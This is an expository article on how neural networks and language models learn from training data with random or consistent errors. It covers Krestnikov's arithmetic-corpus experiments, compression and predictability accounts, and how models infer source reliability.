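Errors in real data are seldom uniform, and few come from an adversary. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of errors between these extremes. The researchers trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding 20 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Because random labels are sometimes right by chance, about 14% of all labels were correct, while each of the nine wrong digits made up about 9.5%. They then shifted the errors towards one wrong digit, in steps, until it was as common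 as the correct one.

Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the favoured wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. Whether the favoured wrong digit looked like the correct one made little difference, although errors biased towards a randomly chosen digit did slightly more harm. This fits the voting condition for random errors, which requires only that the correct answer be more common than any single wrong answer. But the experiment stops where the two are equally common, and a wrong rule applied every time can make the wrong answer much more common than the correct one.

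In newer work on arithmetic, Liu and Lu found addition inside networks trained with 80% wrong answers, but those errors were spread over 112 alternatives. If the rule "add the numbers, then add one more" had produced all the wrong answers, it would have fit four times as many training answers as addition did.

Their frequency filter would probably not help either. It keeps each neuron's strongest wave, and the false rule is made of the same waves as the true one. In the filtered networks, the starting angles of a neuron's two input waves add up to the starting angle of its output wave. The false rule would shift the output wave by one step around the circle. The filter keeps a wave whatever its shift, so it should preserve the false rule just as well as it preserved addition. Krestnikov's experiments test one wrong rule directly in language models.

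### Advice from a predictor that is always wrong

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the missing information when the text states how often a source is wrong. Two small reasoning models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, answered four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt described a predictor that was correct with a stated probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. It then named the option that the predictor had chosen.

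The researchers measured the change in the log-odds of that option, log(p/(1 − p)). A shift of +2 takes an answer from 50% to 88%. Bayes' rule gives the correct shift for a reader who believes the description. The predictor names a given option with probability r if it is right and (1 − r)/3 if it is wrong, so the log-odds should change by

log(3r/(1 − r)).

At 25%, which is chance, the advice is uninformative and the shift should be zero. Below 25%, the model should move away from the named option, and at 0% it should rule that option out.

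| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| 5% | −1.8 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +1.9 | +4.0 |
| 100% | +∞ | +2.1 | +4.4 |

Both models moved towards the advice of a predictor that the prompt described as always wrong. Gemma chose the option the predictor named 49% of the time without the advice and 73% with it, while Qwen went from 49% to 79%. The stated accuracy had some effect, especially on Qwen, but much less than it should have. As the stated accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, the correct shift towards the advice rises by 5.9, but Qwen's rose by 1.5 and Gemma's by 0.4.

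The models could move away from an option when the prompt ruled it out directly. When told that a professor thought the answer was not a particular option, Qwen shifted by −3.1 and Gemma by −1.5. The models seem to have difficulty combining two facts, that the predictor chose an option and that the predictor is always wrong. Describing the source in words worked better than giving a percentage, but both models still moved towards advice from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" by an average of 0.44, compared with more than 2 when the advice came from the user's dog.

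One possible cause is training that rewards a model for following hints. When Guo and colleagues rewarded a small transformer equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, it learned to follow both. They do not claim that this explains the behavior of Gemma and Qwen.

A sceptical reader might also doubt the description of the predictor, and Bayes' rule would then prescribe a different shift. This doubt could justify a weak response to "0%", but hardly a strong one in the wrong direction. The result concerns models of about two billion parameters that read about a source in a prompt, and larger models may do better. Models that Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned on a source's errors, by contrast, did learn to associate wrong answers with the name "Bob".

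## An experiment that pairs correct solutions with random or consistent errors

Krestnikov tested how much the pattern of errors matters by training language models from scratch on mathematics problems, changing the pattern and keeping everything else the same. In the main corpora, half of the solutions are wrong. The errors are random in some corpora and follow one false rule in others.

Each of these corpora contains 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text marks which is correct. In the random version, the program makes a new error for each wrong solution. In the coherent version, it applies one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of a given type. The table shows the three kinds of solution for 3(2x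 + 5) − 4x.

| Solution | After expanding the bracket | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6x + 15 − 4x | 2x + 15 |
| Random error | 6x + 15 − 4x | 2x + 11 |
| Coherent false rule | 6x + 5 − 4x | 2x + 5 |

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They process text one character at a time. They start untrained, so any mathematical ability they have comes from the corpus. Krestnikov trained four models of each size on each corpus, each with a different random start.

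Correct and wrong solutions are equally common, so a model that only matches frequencies should assign half of its probability to each. If a model assigns more than half to correct solutions, something other than frequency must be raising their probability.

### Why pair accuracy misleads

Researchers often measure such a preference by pair accuracy, which is how often a model rates the correct solution above one sampled wrong solution. But the score depends on how many different errors are possible.

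In the random version, the program could have produced an average of 12 different wrong solutions to each problem. A frequency-matching model that has not memorised which error appeared with which problem gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error about 0.04, so its pair accuracy is 100%. In the coherent version, the one possible wrong solution also gets 0.5, so the comparisons are ties and pair accuracy is about 50%. Pair accuracy differs even though both models give correct and wrong solutions the same total probability.

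Krestnikov therefore uses the aggregate share as the main measure:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)).

The sum covers every wrong solution the program could have written for that problem. In the example, the 12 errors have a total probability of 0.5, so the share is 50%. The share is also 50% if the model has memorised the one error in the corpus and gives it the whole 0.5. A frequency-matching model therefore scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors can take.

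A script lists all the wrong solutions by running the same code that generated the corpus, and checks that the list includes the error in the corpus. The model then assigns a probability to each complete solution, and the calculation ignores any other text the model might write. A share of 59% therefore means that the correct solution has 59% of the combined probability of the correct and wrong solutions, not that the model writes a correct solution 59% of the time.

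### Results by size

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: aggregate share | Coherent false rule: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When errors are random, models of every size strongly prefer the truth as measured by pair accuracy, but only the largest do as measured by aggregate share. The largest models exceed the neutral value by 37 points on pair accuracy and 9 points on aggregate share. Between 26 and 86 million parameters, pair accuracy falls slightly while the aggregate share rises by 15 points.

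A third measure helps explain the gap. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the error the corpus contained, the correct solution's share was 77.6% at 86 million parameters. If every problem matched these averages, the model would give about 59% of the probability to the correct solution, 17% to the error it had seen with that problem, and 24% to errors it had never seen there, which a comparison with one error leaves out.

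The 59.0% measurement is fairly secure, because the 95% confidence intervals for the four runs all lie between 57% and 61%. It depends somewhat on which problems are included. The figure comes from about 2,600 problems and excludes those whose possible solutions coincide with the solutions to other problems. Two runs scored on a wider set of about 4,600 problems, including the overlapping ones, averaged 56.3%.

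When the errors follow a coherent false rule, the models show no preference for the truth at any size. This half of the result doesn't depend on the choice of measure, because each problem has only one possible wrong solution, so the probability of an error isn't split among several. Frequency matching also predicts this result, since the two answers are equally common. The models learned the correct rule from half of the corpus and the false rule from the other half about equally well.

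The exception was a false rule that added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. Against it, the correct solution scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, although both solutions were the same length. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. A model may therefore slightly favour the truth over some consistent errors, but it isn't yet clear which ones.

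### Why some readings fall below 50%

A share of 18.6% could reflect a strong preference for falsehood or just poor mathematical ability. A model that can't work out the right solution may give probability to wrong ones without any leaning towards them. Krestnikov calls this a leak and measured it by training models on a related corpus that contained no errors. A perfect model would give the correct solution 100% of the probability. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 99.7%, but the smallest models gave it only 64.1%, so more than a third of their probability went to wrong solutions that had never appeared in training.

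The measured leak doesn't account for the whole shortfall. If an indifferent model lost the same fraction of the half that belongs to the correct solution, its reading would be about 32% at 3.5 million parameters, 47% at 12 million and 49% at 26 million. The actual readings were 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%. The leak may be larger on the main corpus, where Krestnikov has no error-free runs to compare with. Without those runs, the readings for small models are weak evidence about preference in either direction. Readings above 50% are easier to interpret, because a leak can only lower the correct solution's share.

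The readings against the coherent rule are also slightly below 50%, mostly because the false solutions are shorter. A model computes the probability of a solution by multiplying the probabilities of its characters, so each character it is unsure of lowers the solution's probability, and a shorter solution has fewer of them. In the example above, the false rule gives 2x + 5, while the correct rule gives 2x + 15, which is one character longer. Across the corpus, the coherent false solutions are 0.58 characters shorter on average. When Krestnikov counted only problems with two solutions of equal length, the readings rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. In an earlier draft, Krestnikov took the low figures as a sign that the false rules were simpler, but the current version drops that explanation.

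### A second corpus and larger models

The preference against random errors also appears in a corpus from a different generator, where each problem occurs only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The correct solution's share was 50.2% at 3.5 million parameters, 57.6% at 12 million, 59.0% at 26 million and 59.4% at 86 million. The last figure is close to the 59.0% from the main corpus, but here the preference was already present at 12 million parameters, so 86 million is not a general threshold. When the errors followed a coherent rule, the share was between 47.3% and 50.1%, and it was even closer to 50% for solutions of equal length.

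Krestnikov then trained larger models on 500,000 solutions and tested them on about 2,500 problems not in the training text. Some models use the newer Qwen3 design instead of GPT-2's. The following shares are for solutions of equal length. The neutral value here is 50.0% to 51.3%, because a few arithmetic problems come out the same with or without the error.

| Model | Random errors | Coherent false rule | No errors in training |
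|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million, GPT-2 design | 45.5% | 52.4% | 91.0% |
| 202 million, GPT-2 design | 48.5% | 51.9% | 92.2% |
| 413 million, GPT-2 design | 51.2% | 50.5% | 93.8% |
| 418 million, Qwen3 design | 56.8% | 50.2% | 97.9% |
| 474 million, Qwen3 design | 54.9% | 49.9% | 97.2% |

The 86-million-parameter model does not show the preference that appeared on the main corpus. It scored 45.5%, which is half of 91.0% and the score expected from a model with that leak and no preference. Unlike the main test, this one used problems that were not in the training text, but that may not be why the results differ, because the corpora and the amount of repetition also differed.

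A model's design matters as well as its size. The scores of two models with 413 and 418 million parameters differ by more than five points. The smaller one scored 52.3% and 50.1% in its two runs, so it is unclear whether models of that design show the preference on new problems.

In runs from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was about five points above neutral, as long as the model could not predict which error the program would pick. The preference persists across this large increase in size but remains small. The runs were short, and each model trained on less than half of its corpus. Krestnikov stopped at 3.08 billion parameters because the next size, 4.39 billion, did not fit in the memory of the single graphics processor used for these runs.

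### Solutions that the models write themselves

Assigning a probability to a finished solution is easier than producing one, so Krestnikov had the models write out solutions to 500 new problems, always choosing the most probable next character. A computer algebra program checked the answers. Models with 86 million parameters answered 52.8% of the problems correctly when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with coherent errors.

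| Type of problem | Trained with random errors | Trained with coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Factoring | 70.4% | 38.3% |
| Equation solving | 61.0% | 45.7% |

Neither group could do the multi-step arithmetic, which requires carrying digits exactly through long calculations. This lowers both overall scores. On the other three types, the averages are about 70% and 47%.

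The gap is large enough to matter to anyone using such a model, but it is weak evidence that the model favours the truth. Always choosing the most probable character has the same effect as lowering the temperature to near 0. As with the chess models that outplayed their sources, the correct answer can be the most probable one because the errors are spread over many different answers. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data and could do the mathematics would get nearly everything right after training with random errors. After training with errors that follow a coherent rule, it would get about half right, which is close to the 47% result.

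### Swapped names and a small invented world

Mathematics has rules that a model can apply to new problems, whereas ordinary text mostly has facts, so Krestnikov made a similar comparison using 20,000 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia. One version replaces each name with a random name of the same type. The other uses the same substitute for a name throughout, so that "France" always becomes "Japan" and "Paris" becomes "Tokyo". The models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text and then rated 2,000 pairs of new paragraphs.

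With consistent swaps, the models rated the original paragraph above the altered one 45.9% to 48.7% of the time, depending on their size. As with the coherent rule in mathematics, they did not favor the true version. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each paragraph has only one altered form.

Consistent swaps come closer to a false world than a wrong algebra rule does, because they preserve which names appear together. With the two swaps above, "Paris is the capital of France" becomes another true sentence, "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". Other sentences could reveal the swap, for example by placing the renamed city on the Seine if the program didn't rename the river. But a model with at most 86 million parameters, trained on only 20,000 paragraphs, is unlikely to detect this. A larger model that has learned more geography might do better.

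With random swaps, the models preferred the original about 70% of the time, but a frequency-matching model would score close to 100% because a random swap can take thousands of forms. The 70% is therefore not evidence of a preference for truth. Krestnikov also tried the aggregate share on paragraphs with a single name, each with an average of 2,764 possible wrong versions. Even models trained only on unaltered text gave the correct version at most 5.6% of the probability, when they should have given it nearly all. The small probabilities of so many wrong versions add up and swamp the measurement, so the Wikipedia experiment tests only consistent errors.

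The last variation is a small invented world with 50 entities of four types, including minerals and potions, and 15 fixed rules that determine their properties. Only the smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters, were trained on descriptions of it. When half of the descriptions were wrong, the models preferred the correct one 57.7% of the time if the errors were random and 46.6% if they were consistent. The difference is in the same direction as in mathematics. But Krestnikov reports only pair accuracy for this world, so the 57.7% may again come from random errors being spread across different wrong answers. The score also varied widely by type, from 68.7% for minerals to 49.1% for potions.

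### Withdrawn claims and remaining doubts

Summaries of earlier versions of the paper still circulate. The website OpenTrain, for instance, shows an abstract by Krestnikov dated March 2026. According to the abstract, when errors are random, models pick the correct answer 65% of the time at the smallest size and 85% at the largest, and this preference tracks how compressible the errors are. Those percentages are pair accuracies, and in the current version Krestnikov reports that pair accuracy overstates the preference about fourfold at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov also withdraws the claim that the experiments identify compression as the cause.

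The results support a narrower finding. Correct solutions usually have no advantage over equally common coherent errors, but they have a modest advantage over random errors in some models. The first result is better supported because it appeared across several corpora, sizes and designs, with the one exception described above. The advantage over random errors appeared on two small corpora at 86 million parameters, and on new problems it appeared mainly in models with the Qwen3 design.

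A single author did all of this work, and no independent team appears to have repeated it. The code and the results of individual runs are public, so a replication would not be hard to start. The problems on which the aggregate share works well are all short and formal, with a finite list of possible errors, and few claims in ordinary text have such a list. The main models each processed about 41 million characters, whereas commercial models are far larger and train on trillions of words. Training data of that size contains many more facts that could contradict a false rule, so the results could differ for either random or consistent errors.

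*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by testing existing models on official texts that were published with an error and later corrected. Each case has one fixed wrong version and one right version, much like a problem with a coherent error. Of the five models' answers that clearly matched one version, 45% matched the wrong one, which is close to chance.

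The researchers then showed the models both passages for 59 corrections, in both orders, and asked which one applied. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second, and picked the same version in both orders in only 44 of 236 cases. When labels identified the original and the correction, these models chose the corrected version at least 99% of the time. They could use information about which version was right when it was given, but did not already have it. The comparison with the mathematics experiment is loose because the models may have seen both versions in training or neither.

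## Whether compression or predictability explains why consistent errors survive

Krestnikov first published these experiments under the title *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, which was also the proposed explanation. A set of rules takes little space to write down whether it is correct or false, but a list of random errors grows with each error. If training favours the shortest description of the text, it should favour truth over random errors and be neutral between truth and one consistent false rule. Krestnikov's later tests fit this account poorly. They suggest instead that an error's survival depends on whether the model can predict which wrong answer will appear, although that account has gaps too.

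### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding does this. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next characters in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part for the character that comes next, divides that part in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of the characters in the text, and a binary number with about −log₂(width) digits can identify it. An answer with probability 1/2 therefore adds one bit to the file, and one with probability 1/32 adds five.

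The length of the file and the training loss are the same quantity, so minimising one minimises the other, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also sets out. But the loss omits the size of the model, and decoding the file requires the model. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size. With the model's parameters included, the total was 14 times the original size.

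The principle of minimum description length counts both parts. In the standard form, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) review in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the best model H of some data x is the one that minimises

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. A more complicated model is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

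Ordinary training minimises just the second term, so the compression account works only if something else keeps the model simple. The usual candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions over complicated ones.

### A small bit count

In a corpus with a correct theory T₁ and a false theory T₂, Krestnikov writes the total length as

L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(z₁, …, zₙ) + Σ L(aᵢ | theory zᵢ).

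The first two terms describe the theories. The third records which theory produced each answer, and the last specifies whatever the theories don't determine about the answers.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 problems, each answered once, and a random half of the answers are wrong. Each problem has 16 possible wrong answers, and each rule takes 200 bits to describe. Recording whether each answer is right or wrong takes one bit per problem. Specifying a random error takes another four bits, because log₂ 16 = 4, but an error that follows a single false rule takes no more bits, because the rule determines the answer.

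| Wrong answers | Rules | Which theory | Which wrong answer | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false rule | 400 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,400 |
| Eight false rules, picked at random | 1,800 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 26,800 |
| Random errors | 200 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,200 |

Random errors nearly triple the length of the description, but a good compressor would still give them as much total probability as the truth, because the shortest description matches frequencies. In the random case, a correct answer takes one bit, which means a probability of 1/2. Each wrong answer takes five bits, or a probability of 1/32, and the 16 of them together also have a probability of 1/2. A model that gave correct answers 59% of the probability, as Krestnikov's largest models did in the main experiment, would use about 0.02 bits more per answer than one that gave them half.

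Perfect compression therefore explains why a model favors the truth over any single random error, but it can't explain an aggregate share above 50%, which requires an imperfect learner. Krestnikov proposes that the model learns the more compressible theory and encodes the other answers less efficiently.

Another, less interesting possibility is that a model unsure what errors look like gives some probability to wrong answers outside the list that the aggregate share covers. If the model gave the correct answer half the probability and put 30% of the other half on unlisted errors, the correct answer's share would rise from 50% to 59%, though its probability would be unchanged.

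### More false rules, and longer ones

If description length has a graded effect, models should favor the truth more strongly as the set of falsehoods gets more complicated. Krestnikov first tested this on the smallest models, which had 3.5 million parameters, by increasing the number of competing false rules and assigning one at random to each problem.

| False rules | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
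|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 38.7% |

Pair accuracy was consistent with the prediction, but also with a model that only matches frequencies, because each extra rule splits the probability of the wrong solutions further. The largest jump in pair accuracy came between one rule, where the correct and wrong solutions tie, and two rules, while the aggregate share never rose.

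The fall to 38.7% doesn't show that these models favour falsehood, because weak mathematical ability also lowers the figure substantially at this size, and lowers it further as the list of wrong solutions grows. After training without errors, models of this size gave the correct solution 95.1% against one wrong solution, but only 64.1% against all 18. This effect could hide a small advantage for the truth, so the test removes the evidence for a graded effect but doesn't rule one out.

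Krestnikov also measured compressibility directly with gzip, a common compression program. Across nine types of corpus, pair accuracy tended to be higher where wrong solutions compressed worse than correct ones. But in the five corpora in the table above, the aggregate share tended to fall as that gap widened. Adding rules both makes the text more varied and splits the probability of the wrong answers, so the correlation across the nine types is weak evidence about what causes a preference.

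The second test kept a single false rule and made it longer. The rule added a constant from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries to the first multiplication in each problem. These are the results for models with 86 million parameters, where the leak is negligible.

| Constants in the table | Correct solution against the one error in the corpus | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
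| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

The result of the comparison with one error again rose steadily, by 16 points. The aggregate share dropped after the first row and then stayed roughly flat. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false system.

This result is limited evidence against minimum description length in general. With 18 possible wrong solutions, each constant takes about four bits, so a table of 64 constants adds fewer than 300 bits. In a corpus with 5,000 wrong answers, a table that predicts them all saves about 20,000 bits. An ideal compressor would therefore store either table, and the longer one should not make the false rule much less probable.

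The table is also a problem for the predictability account. The models learned it less well as it grew. With 64 constants, the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus was 71.8%, not far below the 77.6% that Krestnikov found for random errors in the main experiment. If unpredictable errors lose probability, the errors from this table should have lost some too, but the aggregate share was 51.3% instead of 59.0%. This may be because the two experiments used different kinds of error.

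Neither account explains the first row. A rule with one constant is the shortest and most predictable of the four, so the truth should have no advantage over it. Yet in the earlier results, this is the false rule that received less probability than the truth, at every model size, including 12 million parameters (63.0%) and 26 million (57.5%). The result is not explained by "multiply, then add a constant" being arguably slightly longer than "multiply", because a longer table should then have increased the truth's advantage.

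### When the model can predict the wrong answer

Krestnikov's third test changed the selector, the rule that decides which wrong answer the program writes. In the central version, the program again adds a constant from a fixed table of ten to the result of the first multiplication. The last digit of one number in the problem determines the constant, so a model can learn to predict the error. In harder versions, the selector is the last digit of the sum of two or three such digits. In the hardest, the program adds up all the numbers in the problem, divides the total, and uses the remainder to choose from all the possible errors, about 17 per problem.

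The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and were tested on problems absent from their training data. The table gives the aggregate share for solutions of equal length. Every row except the last uses the same list of possible wrong solutions.

| What determines the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
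| Sum of all the numbers | 56.1% | 54.8% | – | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Three digits | 47.6% | 48.8% | – | – | – |
| Two digits | 48.6% | 49.2% | – | – | – |
| One digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| One coherent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

The row for the sum of all the numbers is the best evidence against a simple compression account. A program for this selector would be only a line or two long, so an ideal compressor would need few bits to encode these errors. But no model learned the selector, and the shares were close to those for errors chosen at random. The result depended on whether the model could predict the errors, and a short description did not help because the models could not find it.

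Finzi and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small random seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited computing time would find only as much information in the string as in the seed, but any observer limited to a feasible amount of computation would find it almost as unpredictable as coin flips. Finzi and colleagues therefore define description length relative to the computing time available. If the compression account counts only descriptions that the learner can find and use, it makes much the same predictions as the predictability account.

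The one-digit selector doesn't distinguish compression from predictability either, because an error that is made predictable also takes fewer bits to store. If a visible digit determined which of the eight false rules in the bit count above applied, a 30-bit table would replace the 15,000 bits needed to record random choices.

The figures of 43% to 45% are harder to interpret. The model may have shifted towards the false system, giving the errors more than their half of the probability because it has learned what determines them. Or it may be less confident in the correct solution, with the lost probability going to wrong ones. A model that had fully learned the digit rule and matched frequencies would score 50%, so predictability alone does not explain a lower figure. It also does not explain the order of the rows, since one coherent rule is at least as predictable as a rule that depends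 on a digit, yet the correct solution does better against the coherent rule.

Some of the evidence favours the second reading. At 474 million parameters, the models gave the correct solution about 64% of the probability when it was compared only with the wrong solution that the digit selects. If every problem matched the averages, the models would put about 43% of the probability on the correct solution, 24% on the selected error, and a third on errors that the digit rules out. They had therefore only partly learned the selector, and they still rated the correct solution well above the selected error, which is the one in the corpus.

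This doesn't settle the matter, because Krestnikov saved only the ratios between solutions and deleted the models. The ratios can't show whether the correct solution lost probability in absolute terms. The corpora also contained different problems, because the program used the same stream of random numbers to generate problems and to choose random errors. The models trained on one corpus may therefore have become better at the mathematics than those trained on the other.

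### What counts as simple for a network

The strongest recent support for a compression account comes from image classifiers. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) compare the fixed cost of describing a model with the cost of its errors, which grows with the amount of data. A more complex model becomes the better choice once the number of examples exceeds

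(extra bits to describe the model) / (bits saved per example).

If a more complex rule takes 2,000 extra bits and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 20,000 examples.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, while its shape was harder to learn but more reliable. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. In another version, the images carried watermarks that predicted the answer even better than shape, but only for a network that had memorised many patterns. Here the networks relied on shape at first and later switched to the watermarks. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

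The theory clearly predicts something real about these networks. But Marty and colleagues estimate a feature's complexity from the extra loss a network accumulates while learning it, so a simple feature is by definition one that the network learns quickly. This is a sensible way to measure description length for a particular learner, but it means the experiment can't distinguish a preference for short descriptions from a preference for whatever is easy to learn.

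In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of "simple" and distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can learn it. Paren trained transformers on parity problems, in which the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. The transformers learned well despite noisy labels but had trouble learning complex features, even ones that predicted the answer perfectly. Krestnikov's sum of all the numbers seems to be a feature of this kind.

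One reason may be that changing any one of the numbers changes the result. Parity has the same sensitivity. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that the parameter settings with which a transformer represents parity occupy a vanishingly small region, which a random starting point will almost certainly miss. The proof concerns yes-or-no functions of long inputs, so it offers only a plausible explanation for Krestnikov's result.

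Even training that explicitly rewards short descriptions can fail to find them. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed such an objective for transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. For an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a compact, hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard training methods starting from random weights did not find it.

Simplicity bias can also lead a model away from the truth. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the inputs of training examples but left the labels unchanged. For many functions, the transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on similarly noisy data but failed on clean inputs. Peters and colleagues attribute the failure to the transformers learning a simpler function that fits the noisy data about as well as the one that produced the labels. A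 false rule that is easier to learn than the true one might therefore beat it rather than only match it, though Krestnikov's experiments did not include a clear case.

### A test that could separate the accounts

Krestnikov proposes a rerun in which every corpus contains the same problems, a separate stream of random numbers chooses the errors, and the program saves absolute probabilities. This would show whether the one-digit selector takes probability away from the correct solution. It would also show whether models trained on random errors give the correct solution more than half the probability or merely put some of their errors outside the list.

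Separating the effects of compression and predictability would also require selectors that differ in length but that models predict equally well. For instance, one selector could use a single digit and a table of ten constants, and another could use three digits and a table of a thousand, with enough examples for the models to learn both. The frequency of errors, the list of possible wrong solutions and their lengths would have to be the same for both selectors. If description length has its own effect, the correct solution should have a larger share with the longer table, whereas if only predictability matters, its share should be the same with either table.

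## Telling reliable sources from unreliable ones

In Krestnikov's main corpora, nothing marked which solutions were wrong, so a model had little besides the mathematics to tell them apart. But if authors in a corpus who are wrong about one thing tend to be wrong about others, a model can lower its loss by inferring what kind of author wrote a passage.

Suppose half of the authors who write about the road with five towns get 90% of directions right, and the other half get 90% of them backwards. The documents are unsigned. Half of the directions in the corpus are correct, so a model that treats each statement separately gives "north" and "south" equal probability. But if a document opens with a correct direction, Bayes' rule gives a 90% probability that an accurate author wrote it. The next direction is then correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and after two correct directions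 the probability is 0.89. The model is still matching frequencies, but they depend on the earlier statements in the document.

To make these predictions, the model only needs to learn which statements appear together, not which authors are accurate. Swapping "correct" and "backwards" throughout the example would leave every number the same.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives an early demonstration with an "incoherent encyclopedia", in which three types of author write equal shares of the articles. Types A and B each have their own coherent set of beliefs, and type O has no coherent viewpoint. Nothing in the encyclopedia favours A's beliefs over B's, or the reverse. A small network trained on the encyclopedia wrote articles, of which 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The network had learned both coherent sets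 of beliefs, and its internal activity encoded the type of author.

### Truthful sources as a cluster

Joshi and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea for truthfulness. They use "persona" to mean a cluster of sources that share features, such as being mostly truthful, which a model can infer from text. They asked whether a persona lets a model predict how truthful a source will be on a subject the model has never seen that source discuss.

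The researchers trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on the arithmetic corpus described earlier, in which every operator has a true meaning and a false one. Truthful sources use the true meaning 80% to 100% of the time, and untruthful sources use it 0% to 20% of the time. The main test had seven sources and four operators. Three sources appeared with all four operators, while the other four sources appeared with only the first three operators.

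In one version of the corpus, two of the three fully observed sources were truthful and the third was untruthful, so a source's record on some operators predicted its record on the rest. In the other version, each of the three was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between them. The model saw true answers for every operator in both versions, but only the first version had a truthful persona.

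With the persona, the model predicted that sources truthful on the first three operators would be truthful on the fourth, and that untruthful sources would remain untruthful. Without it, ten runs showed no clear pattern. The model even predicted that the most truthful source would be wrong on the fourth operator, because the most similar source in training was wrong there. Having the truth somewhere in the corpus was not enough for the model to link a source's truthfulness on one subject to its truthfulness on another.

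A second test used four sources and 8 to 20 operators. The researchers trained a probe on half of the operators to predict, just before the model answered, whether the answer would be truthful. They tested it on the other half, so it could not succeed by memorising which sources were right about which operators. The probe did better when the corpus contained a truthful persona, and its results varied more without one.

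The probes described earlier found both answers inside the model whether the source was truthful or untruthful, so the persona seems to affect which answer the model gives more than which answers it computes. Fine-tuning might therefore make a model more truthful without teaching it any new answers.

Each equation begins with the name of its source, which makes the task easier than reading unsigned text but may teach the model less about recognising sources. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested similar labels on text from artificial grammars. Models trained with labels at the start of each text were worse at inferring hidden properties of the text from a short prompt than models trained without labels. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels caught up and did better on downstream tasks.

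The researchers also chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, so in the test with two truthful and two untruthful sources, the two pairs differ only in the researchers' labels. The model can learn that there are two groups and which group a source belongs to, but it can't learn from the equations which group is truthful.

### When true statements appear together

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* considers text that doesn't name its sources. It proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model can use one statement to determine how much to rely on its own knowledge when predicting the next.

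Each training example in the experiment contains two subjects, each followed by an answer. With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise, the program draws both at random from all possible answers. The examples are not labelled as true or random.

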